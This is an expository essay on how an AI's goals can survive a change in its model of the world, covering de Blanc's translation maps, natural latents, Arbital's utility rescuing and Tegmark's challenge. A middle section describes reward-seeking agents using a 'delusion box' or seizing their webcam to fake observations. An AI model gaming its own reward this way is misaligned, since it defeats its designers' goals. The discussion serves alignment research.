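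He looks for φ together with a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse. A good pair of maps lets the agent use either model in place of the other. The agent should be able to predict an action's effect in the new model by translating its state into the old model, working out the effect there and translating the result back. It should also predict the same sensor readings from either model.

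He measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). This is zero when the approximation Q equals P, and it is large when Q gives a low probability to something that is likely under P. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where the rightmost matrix in each product applies first. The terms with T compare predictions about movement, and the terms with A compare predictions about sensor readings. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra matrix in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the dimensions. The version above follows the paper's explanation in words.)

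### A corridor with an extra location

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

A computer search found a φ that matches the two ends and the locations next to them almost perfectly. The middle location has no counterpart, so φ divides it between the two inner locations of the old corridor. The table shows the results of applying this φ to the original goal and two others. For the goal of going as far right as possible, the four old locations are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

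| New location | Counterpart in the old model | Stand at the right end | Stand at the second location | Go as far right as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 | 1.495 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The original goal carries over intact, which agrees with intuition, but the goal of standing at the second location does not. The agent now gives the middle location about half the value of the second one, although its old goal did not refer to a middle location. It would choose standing in the middle for certain over a gamble with a 0.4 chance of reaching the second location and a 0.6 chance of ending up at the left end, because 0.503 is more than 0.4.

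The 0.503 comes from how well the old model predicts movement and sensor readings, and the method then uses it as a measure of how much the agent wants to be in the middle. It is hard to say what the number means as a value, because the agent isn't unsure where it is standing and nobody has told it that the middle is half as good.

The translation of the middle location is poor even for prediction. An agent that steps left from the middle will certainly arrive at the second location. Translating the middle into the old model, taking the step there and translating back gives the second location a probability of only about 0.36 and the left end about 0.51.

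De Blanc says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true for the two end locations, but a state that starts in the middle location has a probability of only 0.276 of returning there under φ⁻¹φ, less than its probability of ending up at either neighbour.

The search also found different maps from different random starting points. It used hill-climbing, which makes small changes to φ and φ⁻¹ for as long as they reduce the error, so it could stop at any of several local optima. The φ in the table was the best result from ten runs. Two agents with the same old goal and the same pair of models could therefore adopt different maps, and so different new goals, if each ran its own search.

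### What structure leaves out

Ignoring labels has a deeper problem that even a perfect search wouldn't remove. Suppose a robot looks after a sealed box with a coin inside, and the robot's goal is for the coin to lie heads up. The robot can wait or turn the box over, and its sensor reading is always the same. Its model has two states, heads up and tails up, and turning the box over switches from one to the other.

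Now suppose the robot adopts a new model with exactly the same structure. One map between the models pairs heads with heads and tails with tails, and another swaps them. Both maps preserve all the structure, meet de Blanc's conditions, and have zero error. But a robot that used the second map would turn the coin tails up. We could tell that this was wrong only from the labels or from the history of how the robot came to have the goal.

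In a reply to the paper, Colthurst (2013) argued that an agent would seldom need to construct φ from nothing, because the evidence that leads an agent to change its ontology will usually suggest a mapping too. For example, special relativity limited velocities to the speed of light, but it also came with rules for combining velocities and for calculating how acceleration changes them.

This reply works well for an AI that adopts a theory somebody has written down, and it would help the robot if the new theory specified which state was heads. It helps less with a trained network, whose internal representations can change without anyone stating how the new ones relate to the old.

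Colthurst's main objection was that the agent might not want U∘φ even if φ was correct. In his example, a robot believes that its universe is a line with positions 0 to 9, and it wants to get as far along as possible, so U(x) = x. It then finds that there are 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, and that φ divides the new number by ten and rounds down. Positions 30 to 39 are now all worth 3, so the robot has no reason to move from 30 to 39, but it gains a point by moving from 39 to 40. A robot that wanted to get to the far end would presumably prefer a utility that rose steadily, such as x/10.

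He suggested giving the robot a prior, a probability distribution over possible utility functions. The robot would choose the most probable function whose average over each group of new positions equalled the old value of that group. Positions 30 to 39 would have to average 3, but under x/10 they average 3.45. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this without changing the robot's preferences. Many functions can meet the requirement about averages, just as the equation for the two isotopes has many solutions, so the robot uses the prior to choose among them.

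The prior would express what Colthurst calls meta-preferences, such as preferences for smooth, symmetrical or simple utility functions. He doesn't claim that mathematics can supply them. If designers make a robot cautious about gambling with one resource and it later discovers another, they will have to decide how cautious it should be with the new one, or it may behave in ways they didn't expect.

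De Blanc's φ can avoid the staircase because it is stochastic. In the corridor, when the goal is to go as far right as possible, the middle location gets a value of 1.495, about halfway between those of its neighbours, so every step to the right gains something. Dividing the middle location between two old ones seems right for that goal, but when the goal is to stand at the second location, the same division gives value to a place the agent may have no reason to want. Whether φ is a good translation therefore depends on the goal, which a rule based only on the two models can't take into account.

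De Blanc acknowledges that the method also becomes impractical as models grow. A model with 40 yes-or-no features has about a trillion states, so a map between two such models would have about 10²⁴ entries. He hoped his paper would encourage others to work on the problem.

### An agent that can't leave its old model

Arbital considers what would happen if an agent had no translation map. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, predicts its inputs using every computer program that fits what it has observed, giving more weight to shorter programs. Nobody knows how to look inside an arbitrary program and count the diamonds it represents. So Arbital describes a variant, AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulations of universes made of classical atoms. Because these simulations share a format, a programmer can write a rule that counts the diamonds in any of them.

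When AIXI-atomic sees evidence of nuclear physics, it has no nuclear hypothesis to adopt. The simplest atomic hypothesis that fits the evidence is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating nuclear and quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. AIXI-atomic would then try to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer. Arbital says it isn't obvious what behaviour this would lead to.

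Adding nuclear hypotheses wouldn't help if the utility function still couldn't find diamonds in them. Suppose it gives every nuclear universe the same number, c. If the agent gives atomic universes a total probability of p, which its actions don't affect, the expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = p × EU(a in atomic universes) + (1 − p) × c

The last term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. Even if p is one in a billion, the agent will choose entirely by what its actions would achieve in atomic universes. It would pass up a machine that made tonnes of ordinary diamond in favour of any action that raised the expected amount of diamond in an atomic universe even slightly. As Arbital points out, an agent that gives nuclear universes a probability of zero behaves the same way as one that believes in them but gives them all the same utility.

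An agent that applies its old description literally may therefore be active and harmful, using all its resources for the sake of worlds that almost certainly don't exist. Whether an agent should keep any version of a value whose object turns out not to exist is a separate question. But diamonds do exist, and AIXI-atomic misses them only because its utility function recognises them in a single format.

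AIXI-atomic can't switch from counting basic carbon atoms to counting nuclei with six protons. Arbital calls this switch *utility rebinding* and knew of no candidate formula for it. De Blanc's rule is a formula of roughly the right kind, but it only works for models small enough to write out as matrices.

A realistic AI might need to do something similar even without a change in physics, because it would model the world at several levels. It might think about an aeroplane's wings when studying lift, and about atoms when studying corrosion. A goal stated at one level would have to keep its meaning when the AI reasoned at another.

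### Goals about inputs and goals about the model

A goal about the agent's own inputs, such as AIXI's goal of maximizing reward, never needs translating, but it isn't a goal about diamonds. Arbital notes that an AI that wanted to receive pictures of diamonds would take control of its webcam and show it such pictures.

The computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised this problem with a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any it chooses. Suppose an agent seeks a reward that can't exceed 1. If the box exists, the agent would get 1 every time by using it, and expects an average of r, which is below 1, if it doesn't use it. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists. Using the box is then worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). If r is 0.9, the agent prefers the box once P is above about 0.91, and it can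 become more confident than that by exploring. Ring and Orseau argued that agents that seek to reach a goal defined by their observations, or to predict their observations correctly, would also use the box.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to keep the goal about the world. The agent first learns a model q from its history h of actions and observations. It then evaluates the history by what was probably happening in the model:

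u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where the sum runs over possible histories z of the model's hidden states. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs, which he can't see or hear but believes to be resting in the kitchen. Because he cares about the dogs and not about seeing them, he has a reason to avoid anything that would stop him from finding out how they are.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment has three hidden yes-or-no variables. The agent's sensors show two of them, and it scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. The variables usually follow a repeating pattern, but at each step they have a 1 per cent chance of departing from it. The agent can use a delusion box to set its own sensor readings, but then it couldn't notice these departures and would guess the third variable less accurately, so it leaves the box alone. Hibbard showed this only for particular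 examples. He also notes that an agent that had learned the model of a fully predictable environment would no longer need its sensors.

The designers don't know which model the agent will learn, so they can't define its utility function directly over the model's states. They have to provide a *specification*, such as John Smith's name, address and photographs, and the agent has to find something in its model that matches. This suggests that Hibbard's agent could handle a change of ontology by matching the specification against each new model without consulting the old one, whereas de Blanc's agent translates from the new model into the old one. John Smith's photographs would still fit him after the agent learned quantum physics. The specification works much like a primary intension, because what it picks out depends on how the world turns out to be.

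The difficulty then lies in the matching. Hibbard assumes the agent has a matching algorithm but doesn't describe one. In his example, the specification is "the variable that the sensors don't show". If a better model contained a fourth variable that was also hidden, the specification would fit two variables and the agent would have to choose between them. Hibbard recognises that a specification can match several things or nothing, but he expects human designers to know enough about the physical world to write flexible specifications.

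Arbital suggests specifying diamond either by its structure, as things that are each bound to four similar things, or as the cause of pictures of diamonds. Either specification could match several things in the new model. The causes of a picture, for example, include the light and the photographer. Arbital recommends that the AI ask the programmers when there are several matches, but the AI also has to find the programmers in its new model. If it represented them as objects made of carbon atoms, they will be as hard to find as the diamonds.

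### The pointers problem

Designers can write a specification of diamond, but the goal of giving people what they value is harder to specify. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are about the variables in people's own models of the world. We care about trees and about whether other people are happy, both of which we infer from what we see and hear. Statisticians call such inferred quantities *latent variables*.

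He begins with an AI that shows someone pictures of several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world there is a genocide in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar world without one. The person gives a low rank to worlds whose pictures show mass graves, usually in news broadcasts. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. It has learned what raises the person's estimate of how good a world is, but the person cares about what is actually happening in that world.

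Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures would avoid this mistake only if they could foresee what the actions would do. Some actions may not even fit their model of the world. A person in the Middle Ages, for example, couldn't have said anything useful about genetic engineering. Watching people's behaviour has limits too, because someone may care about the happiness of people their choices will never affect.

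If the AI uses the person's model of the world, it may make bad predictions because that model may be wrong, but if it uses its own model, the variables that the person's values depend on may not be defined in it. The *pointers problem* is to determine which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, if any do. Wentworth thinks this is harder than the part of the problem that concerns values. An AI can't learn a function of a person's latent variables until it has some account of what those variables are.

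Here the philosophical question of what a concept refers to becomes a practical obstacle. The question of when an AI's goal survives a new ontology has the same form, except that the AI's old model takes the place of the person's. In a 2021 follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski separates several related problems that readers had conflated. For instance, an AI might contain a variable that corresponds exactly to "tree", but its designers might still not know how to make its goal depend on that variable.

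There may also be no general rule that determines the right correspondence for everyone. Two people who learn that solid objects are mostly empty space may adapt their values in different ways, and an AI that serves them would have to account for how each would want to adapt.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) looks for conditions that guarantee a concept in one model has a counterpart in another. Making the same predictions isn't enough, because models with very different internal structures can do that, a point the paper takes from Quine. In practice, though, people manage to talk to each other, and a baby can learn a word from a few examples. The paper also cites evidence that neural networks contain recognisable human concepts and that different networks develop similar representations. But many networks learn from text and photographs made by people,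 so their similarity may be partly due to shared data.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but each explains the observations with a different latent variable. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

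Mediation means that once we know Λ, we can't learn anything more about one part of the world by studying the other. Redundancy means we can work out Λ from either part alone. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are two separate regions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature, then temperature is approximately a natural latent. We can find the temperature by measuring either region, and once we know it, studying how individual molecules move in one region doesn't help us predict how they move in the other.

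Their main theorem is that any latent variable that satisfies mediation determines any latent variable that satisfies redundancy. Suppose Bob's variable satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy. Given the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, since both are Alice's variable. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can have only one possible value, so the value of Bob's variable determines the value of Alice's.

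Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's variable also satisfies mediation. They prove that it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's variable, whichever mediating variable he uses, if and only if it is a natural latent. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

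If Alice's model is an AI's old ontology and Bob's is its new one, the theorem guarantees that a function translates Bob's variable into Alice's. This function has the same role as de Blanc's φ, but it is deterministic, so it maps each new state to a single old one. An old goal that depends only on a natural latent therefore has a definite value in the new model.

### Two batches of coin flips

The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions fail slightly. If mediation fails by ε_med bits and redundancy by ε_red bits, someone who knows Bob's variable has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip.

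The paper illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Before any flips, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median result, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The more common side satisfies redundancy approximately, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Without any information about the coin, the uncertainty would be one bit.

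Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6 per cent of possible coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

Suppose a machine sorts coins into heads-prone and tails-prone, and its goal is to collect the heads-prone ones. A new model then gives each coin an exact probability of landing heads. The machine can keep its goal by collecting coins with a probability above one half. But the old categories were unreliable for nearly fair coins, so the machine will have to decide whether its original goal included a coin with a probability of 0.501.

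### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The theorem requires the two models to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but an agent often replaces a model because its predictions were wrong. In de Blanc's corridor, the old model predicts that an agent starting at the left end will reach the right end in three steps, and the new model predicts four, so the theorem doesn't apply to those observations. It could apply to a narrower set, because the models need to agree only about the parts of the world used to define the concept. Chemists and nuclear physicists make the same predictions about whether one chip of a stone will scratch glass if another chip from it does, so "diamond" could carry over even though they disagree about what happens inside a reactor.

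Both models must also account for everything the two parts of the world have in common, and many concepts have no natural latent. If the chips share an unusual mix of isotopes and the observations include precise weights, knowing that both chips are diamond no longer makes the observations independent, so "diamond" fails mediation. Whether a concept is natural therefore depends on what the agents observe and how they divide it into parts.

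A translation error that is small in bits can still matter a lot in value. Suppose a translation is wrong in a random 1 per cent of cases. That leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, but those cases might include every disaster the designers wanted to prevent. The bound is also an average over the observations the agents expect, but an AI that maximises a utility function will look for unusual outcomes that score highly, and the translation may be worst for those.

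The theorem also doesn't determine how much a translated concept should matter. If a new model divides an old category, a goal that depends only on the old latent variable will treat all the new kinds alike. The hospital AI would keep valuing an hour of paralysis as much as an hour of sleep. Wentworth and Lorell don't claim to solve this problem. They also say that agents who want to communicate would still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which natural latents.

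### Repairs and rival theories

Their post introducing *Natural Latents* explains that an earlier paper used *stochastic* natural latents. These meet a weaker form of redundancy, in which neither part of the world has to determine the latent variable, but once someone has seen one part, the other tells them nothing more about the variable. This made the guarantees less satisfying. By 2025 they believed they had proved that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one that is nearly as good.

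Other researchers then found an invalid step in that proof and a counterexample to its bound. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem about Alice and Bob, but it left open how often deterministic natural latents exist. In 2026 Lorell obtained a new proof with the help of language models, and the proof checker Lean verified it. It shows that the deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic one's. If the stochastic errors added up to 0.001 bits, the deterministic errors could total almost 1.8 bits, which is more than the entire uncertainty about which side of Carol's coin is more common. Others have since reduced the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true figure is around 2, which would be small enough to make the result useful for approximate concepts.

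*Condensation* (2025) introduces Sam Eisenstat's rival theory of concepts, which also addresses how an agent should choose its latent variables, using the theory of how to encode information. Like its rival, it is meant to explain when different agents will arrive at the same concepts.

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that existing work on natural latents covers too few types of concept and connects the mathematics to its examples too loosely. This criticism seems fair if the theory is to be used to preserve an AI's goals, because temperature and the bias of a coin are unusually well-behaved concepts, and "what Ana wants" may be nothing like them.

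### Could a program find the match?

If an old concept does have a counterpart, *automated ontology identification* would use a program to find it. People would answer a question such as "is the diamond in the vault?" for a set of easy cases. The program would then search the AI's internal calculations for a *reporter*, a rule for answering the same question in cases people can't judge.

A useful reporter correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set. A safe reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no, though it may wrongly answer no. Suppose a program could always find a reporter that met both conditions, as long as any cases were left. We could add the new yes cases to the easy set, find another reporter for the larger set, and repeat. The combined system would answer yes whenever any of its reporters did, and it would be safe because each of them was safe. The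 process would end only when the system answered every case correctly.

That conclusion is hard to believe, because how we extend a concept to strange cases can depend on what we value. Imagine that a surgical AI turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to its molecules. Every organ works, but the dog will starve because it can't digest any food on Earth. An owner who knew nothing about mirror-image molecules might look at the dog and say it was healthy. If the AI did the same to a diamond, nobody would mind. The easy cases contained only factual answers about dogs and diamonds, so it is unclear how the program could have learned that mirroring matters for one and not the other.

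The argument assumes that the program can keep finding reporters for ever larger sets of cases, including cases where the question has no clear answer, so it doesn't show that automated ontology identification is impossible. Without that assumption, a reporter could answer "ambiguous" when a case was too strange, and an AI could choose only plans that clearly kept the diamond in the vault.

But a reporter would then have to recognise which cases were too strange. Moving or rotating a dog is harmless, but mirroring it is fatal, although all three are simple geometrical changes. A reporter that stopped at every unfamiliar change would be safe but of little use. To stop only at the changes that matter, it would need information about what people want from a healthy dog, which the answers to the easy cases may not contain.

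## When a concept refers to nothing, or to two things at once

The diamond AI could keep its goal after learning nuclear physics because nuclear physics explained what diamond is made of. A new theory can also show that the object of a goal doesn't exist. In the late eighteenth century many chemists explained heat by caloric, an invisible fluid that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones, and Antoine Lavoisier listed it among the elements in 1789. Physicists later explained the same observations by the motion of particles. Their theory kept heat but included no such fluid. A reader of Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) suggested that it is far harder to cope with learning that something isn't real than with learning that it isn't fundamental.

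### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* offers a rule for the easier discovery. If X turns out to consist of Y, an agent should by default value Y as it valued X:

U*(Y) = U(X), where U is the old utility function and U* is the new one

Arbital presents this as a claim about what agents ought to value, and says other considerations can override it. The name echoes "saving the phenomena", the principle that a new theory must still reproduce the old observations, as Copernicus's theory does for the apparent rising of the Sun.

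The main example is a species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the world to be warm and wouldn't settle for just feeling warmth, much as most of us want our friends to be happy and not just seem happy. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members despair, because imagining particles bumping into each other gives nobody a pleasant feeling. They conclude that heat doesn't exist and that their nerves have been giving them false signals.

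Arbital replies that the moving particles are heat, just as a set of woven threads is a sock. Thinking about the particles doesn't produce the glow because emotions respond to a built-in picture of the world rather than one learned from physics. Arbital therefore says the species should practise imagining warmth whenever it thinks of fast-moving particles.

On this account, people who say "there is really no heat" are combining the fact that heat isn't a basic property in physics with the value judgment that only a basic property would be worth wanting. One can accept the fact without the value judgment. This seems right, and it applies to the diamond AI too. A rule that gives a count of zero diamonds because carbon atoms have parts makes diamonds valuable only if their atoms have no parts, a condition that nobody who asked for diamonds had in mind.

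Arbital also suggests asking what you would have valued if you had always known the truth and nobody had told you to despair about it. People who grew up knowing what heat is would presumably still prefer warm summers. The test is less useful for caloric, because people who had always known the truth would never have formed an attitude toward it.

### Three agents

Arbital distinguishes three agents that might face the discovery about heat. The confused agent has feelings about warmth but no settled way of applying them to particles, and it wants to resolve the tension. The heat-indifferent agent has erased all its feelings about warmth. The heat-valuing agent has the same feelings about disordered motion that the confused agent has about warmth.

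The heat-indifferent agent and the heat-valuing agent are both stable, since neither wants to become the other. Arbital admits that a desire for coherence therefore can't determine which of them the confused agent should become. Petersen's proposal that an AI should specify its goals by seeking coherence has the same gap here as in the isotope case.

Arbital appeals instead to the confused agent's intuition that it wouldn't be sensible to become an agent that gives everything a value of zero. Friends and happiness also consist of parts, so all of the agent's values could be at stake, and in that case the appeal is persuasive. It is less persuasive for a single value, because an agent that gave up warmth and kept friendship would still have plenty to pursue. The case for keeping warmth then has to rest on the fact that the agent still wants it.

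An AI might have no such feelings left over. If its utility function counts only basic heat and it has no other attitude to warmth, it may not be confused. Designers who want it to come to value heat would need to give it the rule for doing so before it learns about particles.

The argument is also circular, as Arbital acknowledges. Many people think rightness is a basic property that would compel any intelligent agent who knew about it. If no such property exists, "should" also needs rescuing, but the recommendation to rescue it depends on "should". Arbital replies that the result is self-consistent, because someone who has rescued the concept will still think it was better to do so. But the heat-indifferent agent also approves of what it has become, so self-approval is little evidence for either choice.

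### Caloric fluid and divine command

The rule for heat doesn't apply directly to caloric, because caloric doesn't exist. Suppose a member of the warmth-loving species learned the caloric theory and came to believe that caloric made warmth good. When scientists abandon the theory, she could stop caring about warmth, or value whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity. She could also go back to liking warmth as she did before she heard of caloric, and apply that liking to what physicists now say about warm things.

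Arbital compares her with someone who believes that goodness is whatever God wants and then concludes there is no God. This person could despair that nothing can take God's place, apply the theory to whatever is most like a God, or return to the moral feelings they had before the theory. Arbital predicts that most confused people will find the last option the most appealing.

| Response | Caloric | Divine command | What it preserves |
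|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the value | Stop caring about warmth | Treat nothing as good | The extension, if the theory's description fixed it |
| Find the nearest surviving thing | Value electricity | Obey the nearest thing to a God | Part of the way of representing |
| Return to the earlier attitude | Value the particle motion in warm things | Apply the earlier moral feelings to a world without God | The extension, if contact with examples fixed it |

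Dropping the value preserves the goal only by a coarse standard of sameness, which compares just what goals pick out in the actual world. If "caloric" meant "the fluid that makes things hot", the old goal picked out nothing, so by this standard it matches having no goal about heat at all. An agent that still values caloric but believes there isn't any has kept the intension of its goal, and it would start collecting caloric if it found evidence that caloric exists. The person who despairs at God's absence is like this agent, because she still wants what she believes she can't have.

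Choosing the nearest surviving thing preserves part of the old representation. Electricity, for example, can flow from one body to another, as caloric was thought to. But nearness, unlike sameness, isn't transitive. If B is the nearest thing to A, and after another revolution in physics C is the nearest thing to B, C may have almost nothing in common with A. An AI that made the smallest available change each time could end up far from its original goal. So nearness can't be what makes two goals the same, though it may be a reasonable way to choose a substitute.

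Returning to the earlier attitude keeps the concept referring to the same things, as Putnam's account of water would suggest. People liked hot baths and fires before anyone had a theory of heat, and if those examples fixed what "warmth" referred to, it referred to particle motion all along. This works less well for goodness, because people agree much more about which baths are hot than about which acts are good.

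It also requires an earlier attitude to return to. An Arbital example describes aliens whose most basic moral rule is to obey a Hive Queen who knows everything. If they discover that she doesn't, they have no earlier attitude to fall back on. They might decide to obey a queen who merely knows a lot, or try to build one who knows more. An AI with a utility function written in terms of caloric is in a similar position, even if its programmers remember why they wanted warmth.

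Some theories about value can survive when our understanding of physics changes. Suppose Alice believes in private property, and then realises that property consists of atoms and that her own body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. Because her belief never depended on a mistake about atoms, she can keep the whole theory and say that she owns a changing collection of them.

Arbital doesn't settle which explicit theories to keep. A value shouldn't be discarded just because it arose from a mistake. The view that every thinking being has rights, for example, may owe something to the belief that God created all souls equal, and many people who reject that belief would want to keep the view. But many other moral theories are incoherent or cruel, and an AI that preserved all of them could do great harm.

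### Tegmark's physics challenge

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) pointed out that an AI has reason both to improve its model of the world and to keep its goals, and argued that these aims can conflict. He imagined an AI with the goal of maximizing the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it tries to make people more compassionate and to get more of them to church. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thought that this sort of discovery could undermine almost any goal we might give an AI, and suspected that this included the goal of making human life as meaningful as possible.

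Setting quantum effects aside, he thought that a well-defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, and it isn't clear that time has an end. He concluded that, of the goals we can now program, only those stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, are sure to stay well defined. But he knew of none that we would want an AI to maximize. Maximizing entropy would eventually make the universe uniform and lifeless. Maximizing the amount of consciousness might favour ten billion people in unbearable pain over nine billion happy ones.

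Tegmark also doubted that an AI would keep a goal once it understood where the goal came from. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, but people who understand this still use contraceptives. An AI might regard the goal we gave it the way we regard the "goal" of our genes.

In a reply that Tegmark made public, Yudkowsky agreed that souls were a reasonable example, but denied that the AI's utility function would have to change. Suppose the function can detect souls perfectly in any universe, but the universes that the AI considers likely contain none. The AI might then behave badly while keeping the same goal, basing most of its choices on unlikely universes with hidden souls, much as AIXI-atomic acts for the sake of universes made of classical atoms. Yudkowsky also rejected the comparison with genes, because evolution never gave people an explicit goal of spreading their genes, so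 people who use contraceptives aren't abandoning a goal they had.

Yudkowsky thought goals stated in physical terms were no safer than others. If the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, is even slightly wrong, a utility function defined over its states will fail when physicists replace the theory. He expected designers to have an AI learn its goals, along with a method for connecting them to each new model. He thought this would be hard but not impossible, since people learned that brains are made of neurons and still understood what happiness is.

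Yudkowsky's answer about souls is convincing if the soul detector gives a result for every universe. Such a goal is *empty* in our universe, so every likely outcome gets the same score. But Tegmark also worried about *undefined* goals, which give some outcomes no score. "The meaningfulness of human life" may be too confused a concept for a perfect detector to exist. Tegmark accepted Yudkowsky's points, but in the discussion that followed he still doubted that anything would count as a solution if a goal turned out to be fundamentally confused.

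The mathematician Olle Häggström later assessed the challenge in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) as one of four criticisms of the theory that intelligent agents will protect their final goals and pursue certain subgoals. He judged the criticisms "far from conclusive" but thought they gave reason for caution about the theory's predictions.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) defends the theory with a form of Omohundro's argument that bears on Tegmark's comparison with genes. An AI that wants paperclips would usually refuse to switch to the goal of preserving ecosystems, because the switch would lead to fewer paperclips. If it switched because ecosystems were worthier, its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This is a good reason to doubt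 that understanding a goal's origin would make an AI give it up. But the AI can compare the two options only if it can still count paperclips, and Tegmark's challenge was that a discovery might leave it with nothing definite to count.

### How people cope

In his 2012 post, Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its utility function is defined over the everyday objects in its model of the world. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, so the utility function no longer receives the inputs it requires, and the robot crashes. When Yudkowsky pointed to people as proof that the problem can be solved, Dai objected that people may not have a general ability to solve it.

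People who learn particle physics don't crash, but Dai thinks this is because they never make the replacement. They still divide the world into themselves, other people and inert matter, and add rules of thumb for when to consult physics. A nurse can use chemistry to work out the dose of a painkiller without deciding which movements of particles constitute pain. She still represents pain as she did before, so she doesn't need to translate her concern for patients into the language of physics.

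An AI could use the same strategy. Dai's robot would have kept working if it had used its old model for its goals and the new one only for predictions. It would still have needed a link between the two, such as de Blanc's translation map, to tell what a predicted arrangement of particles meant for the coins.

Dai calls the human strategy clever but doubts that it would work in a future where people had countless copies of themselves or merged into group minds. A selfish person today can favour whoever is labelled "self" in their model. If a thousand copies have an equal claim to that label, the old model doesn't determine which of them to favour.

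Loss of religious faith is a disputed example of an ontological crisis. The LessWrong wiki entry *ontological crisis* describes it as a clear case in humans. Dai disagrees, arguing that a model containing gods, oneself, other people and matter hardly changes when the believer sets the number of gods to zero.

A reader objected that the change is enormous for someone whose only moral principle is to do what God wants, since that person goes from one principle to none. Dai replied that he doubted anyone really lived by such a principle, and that people who profess it can fall back on their other motives. He is probably right about most believers, who also love their families and dislike cruelty. But an AI could be built with only one goal, and removing one object from its model might then leave it with nothing to pursue.

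Dai also takes seriously the possibility that the problem has no solution. Evolution assembled our models of the world piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to translate our values into physics, and an arbitrary translation wouldn't satisfy many people. The heat example can't rule this out, because heat has an unusually neat counterpart in physics. Arbital concedes that the gap between mind and brain is wider. For such cases, it advises looking for the best available match and not panicking before finding one.

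### Air without phlogiston

Some concepts cover more than one thing. Arbital considers people who valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one kind of warmth. Chili peppers trigger some of the same nerve endings as high temperatures do, even when the peppers are cold. Under the default rule, these people would value two physical kinds, though learning that the two differ might lead them to care about only one. In this case, each example clearly belongs to one kind or the other.

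The philosopher Philip Kitcher described a subtler case in 1978, in which one expression referred to something on some occasions and to nothing on others. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas, now called oxygen, in which candles burned with unusual vigour. He reasoned that the gas was air that had lost its phlogiston and so could absorb more from the candle, and he named it "dephlogisticated air".

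According to Kitcher, "phlogiston" never referred to anything, because burning things give off no such substance. When chemists used "dephlogisticated air" to mean whatever remains after phlogiston leaves ordinary air, they also referred to nothing. But when Priestley reported how light and easy his chest felt after he breathed dephlogisticated air, he was talking about the gas he had inhaled, which was oxygen. Kitcher called the set of ways speakers fix a term's reference its *reference potential*. Which way applies depends on what the speaker is doing on that occasion.

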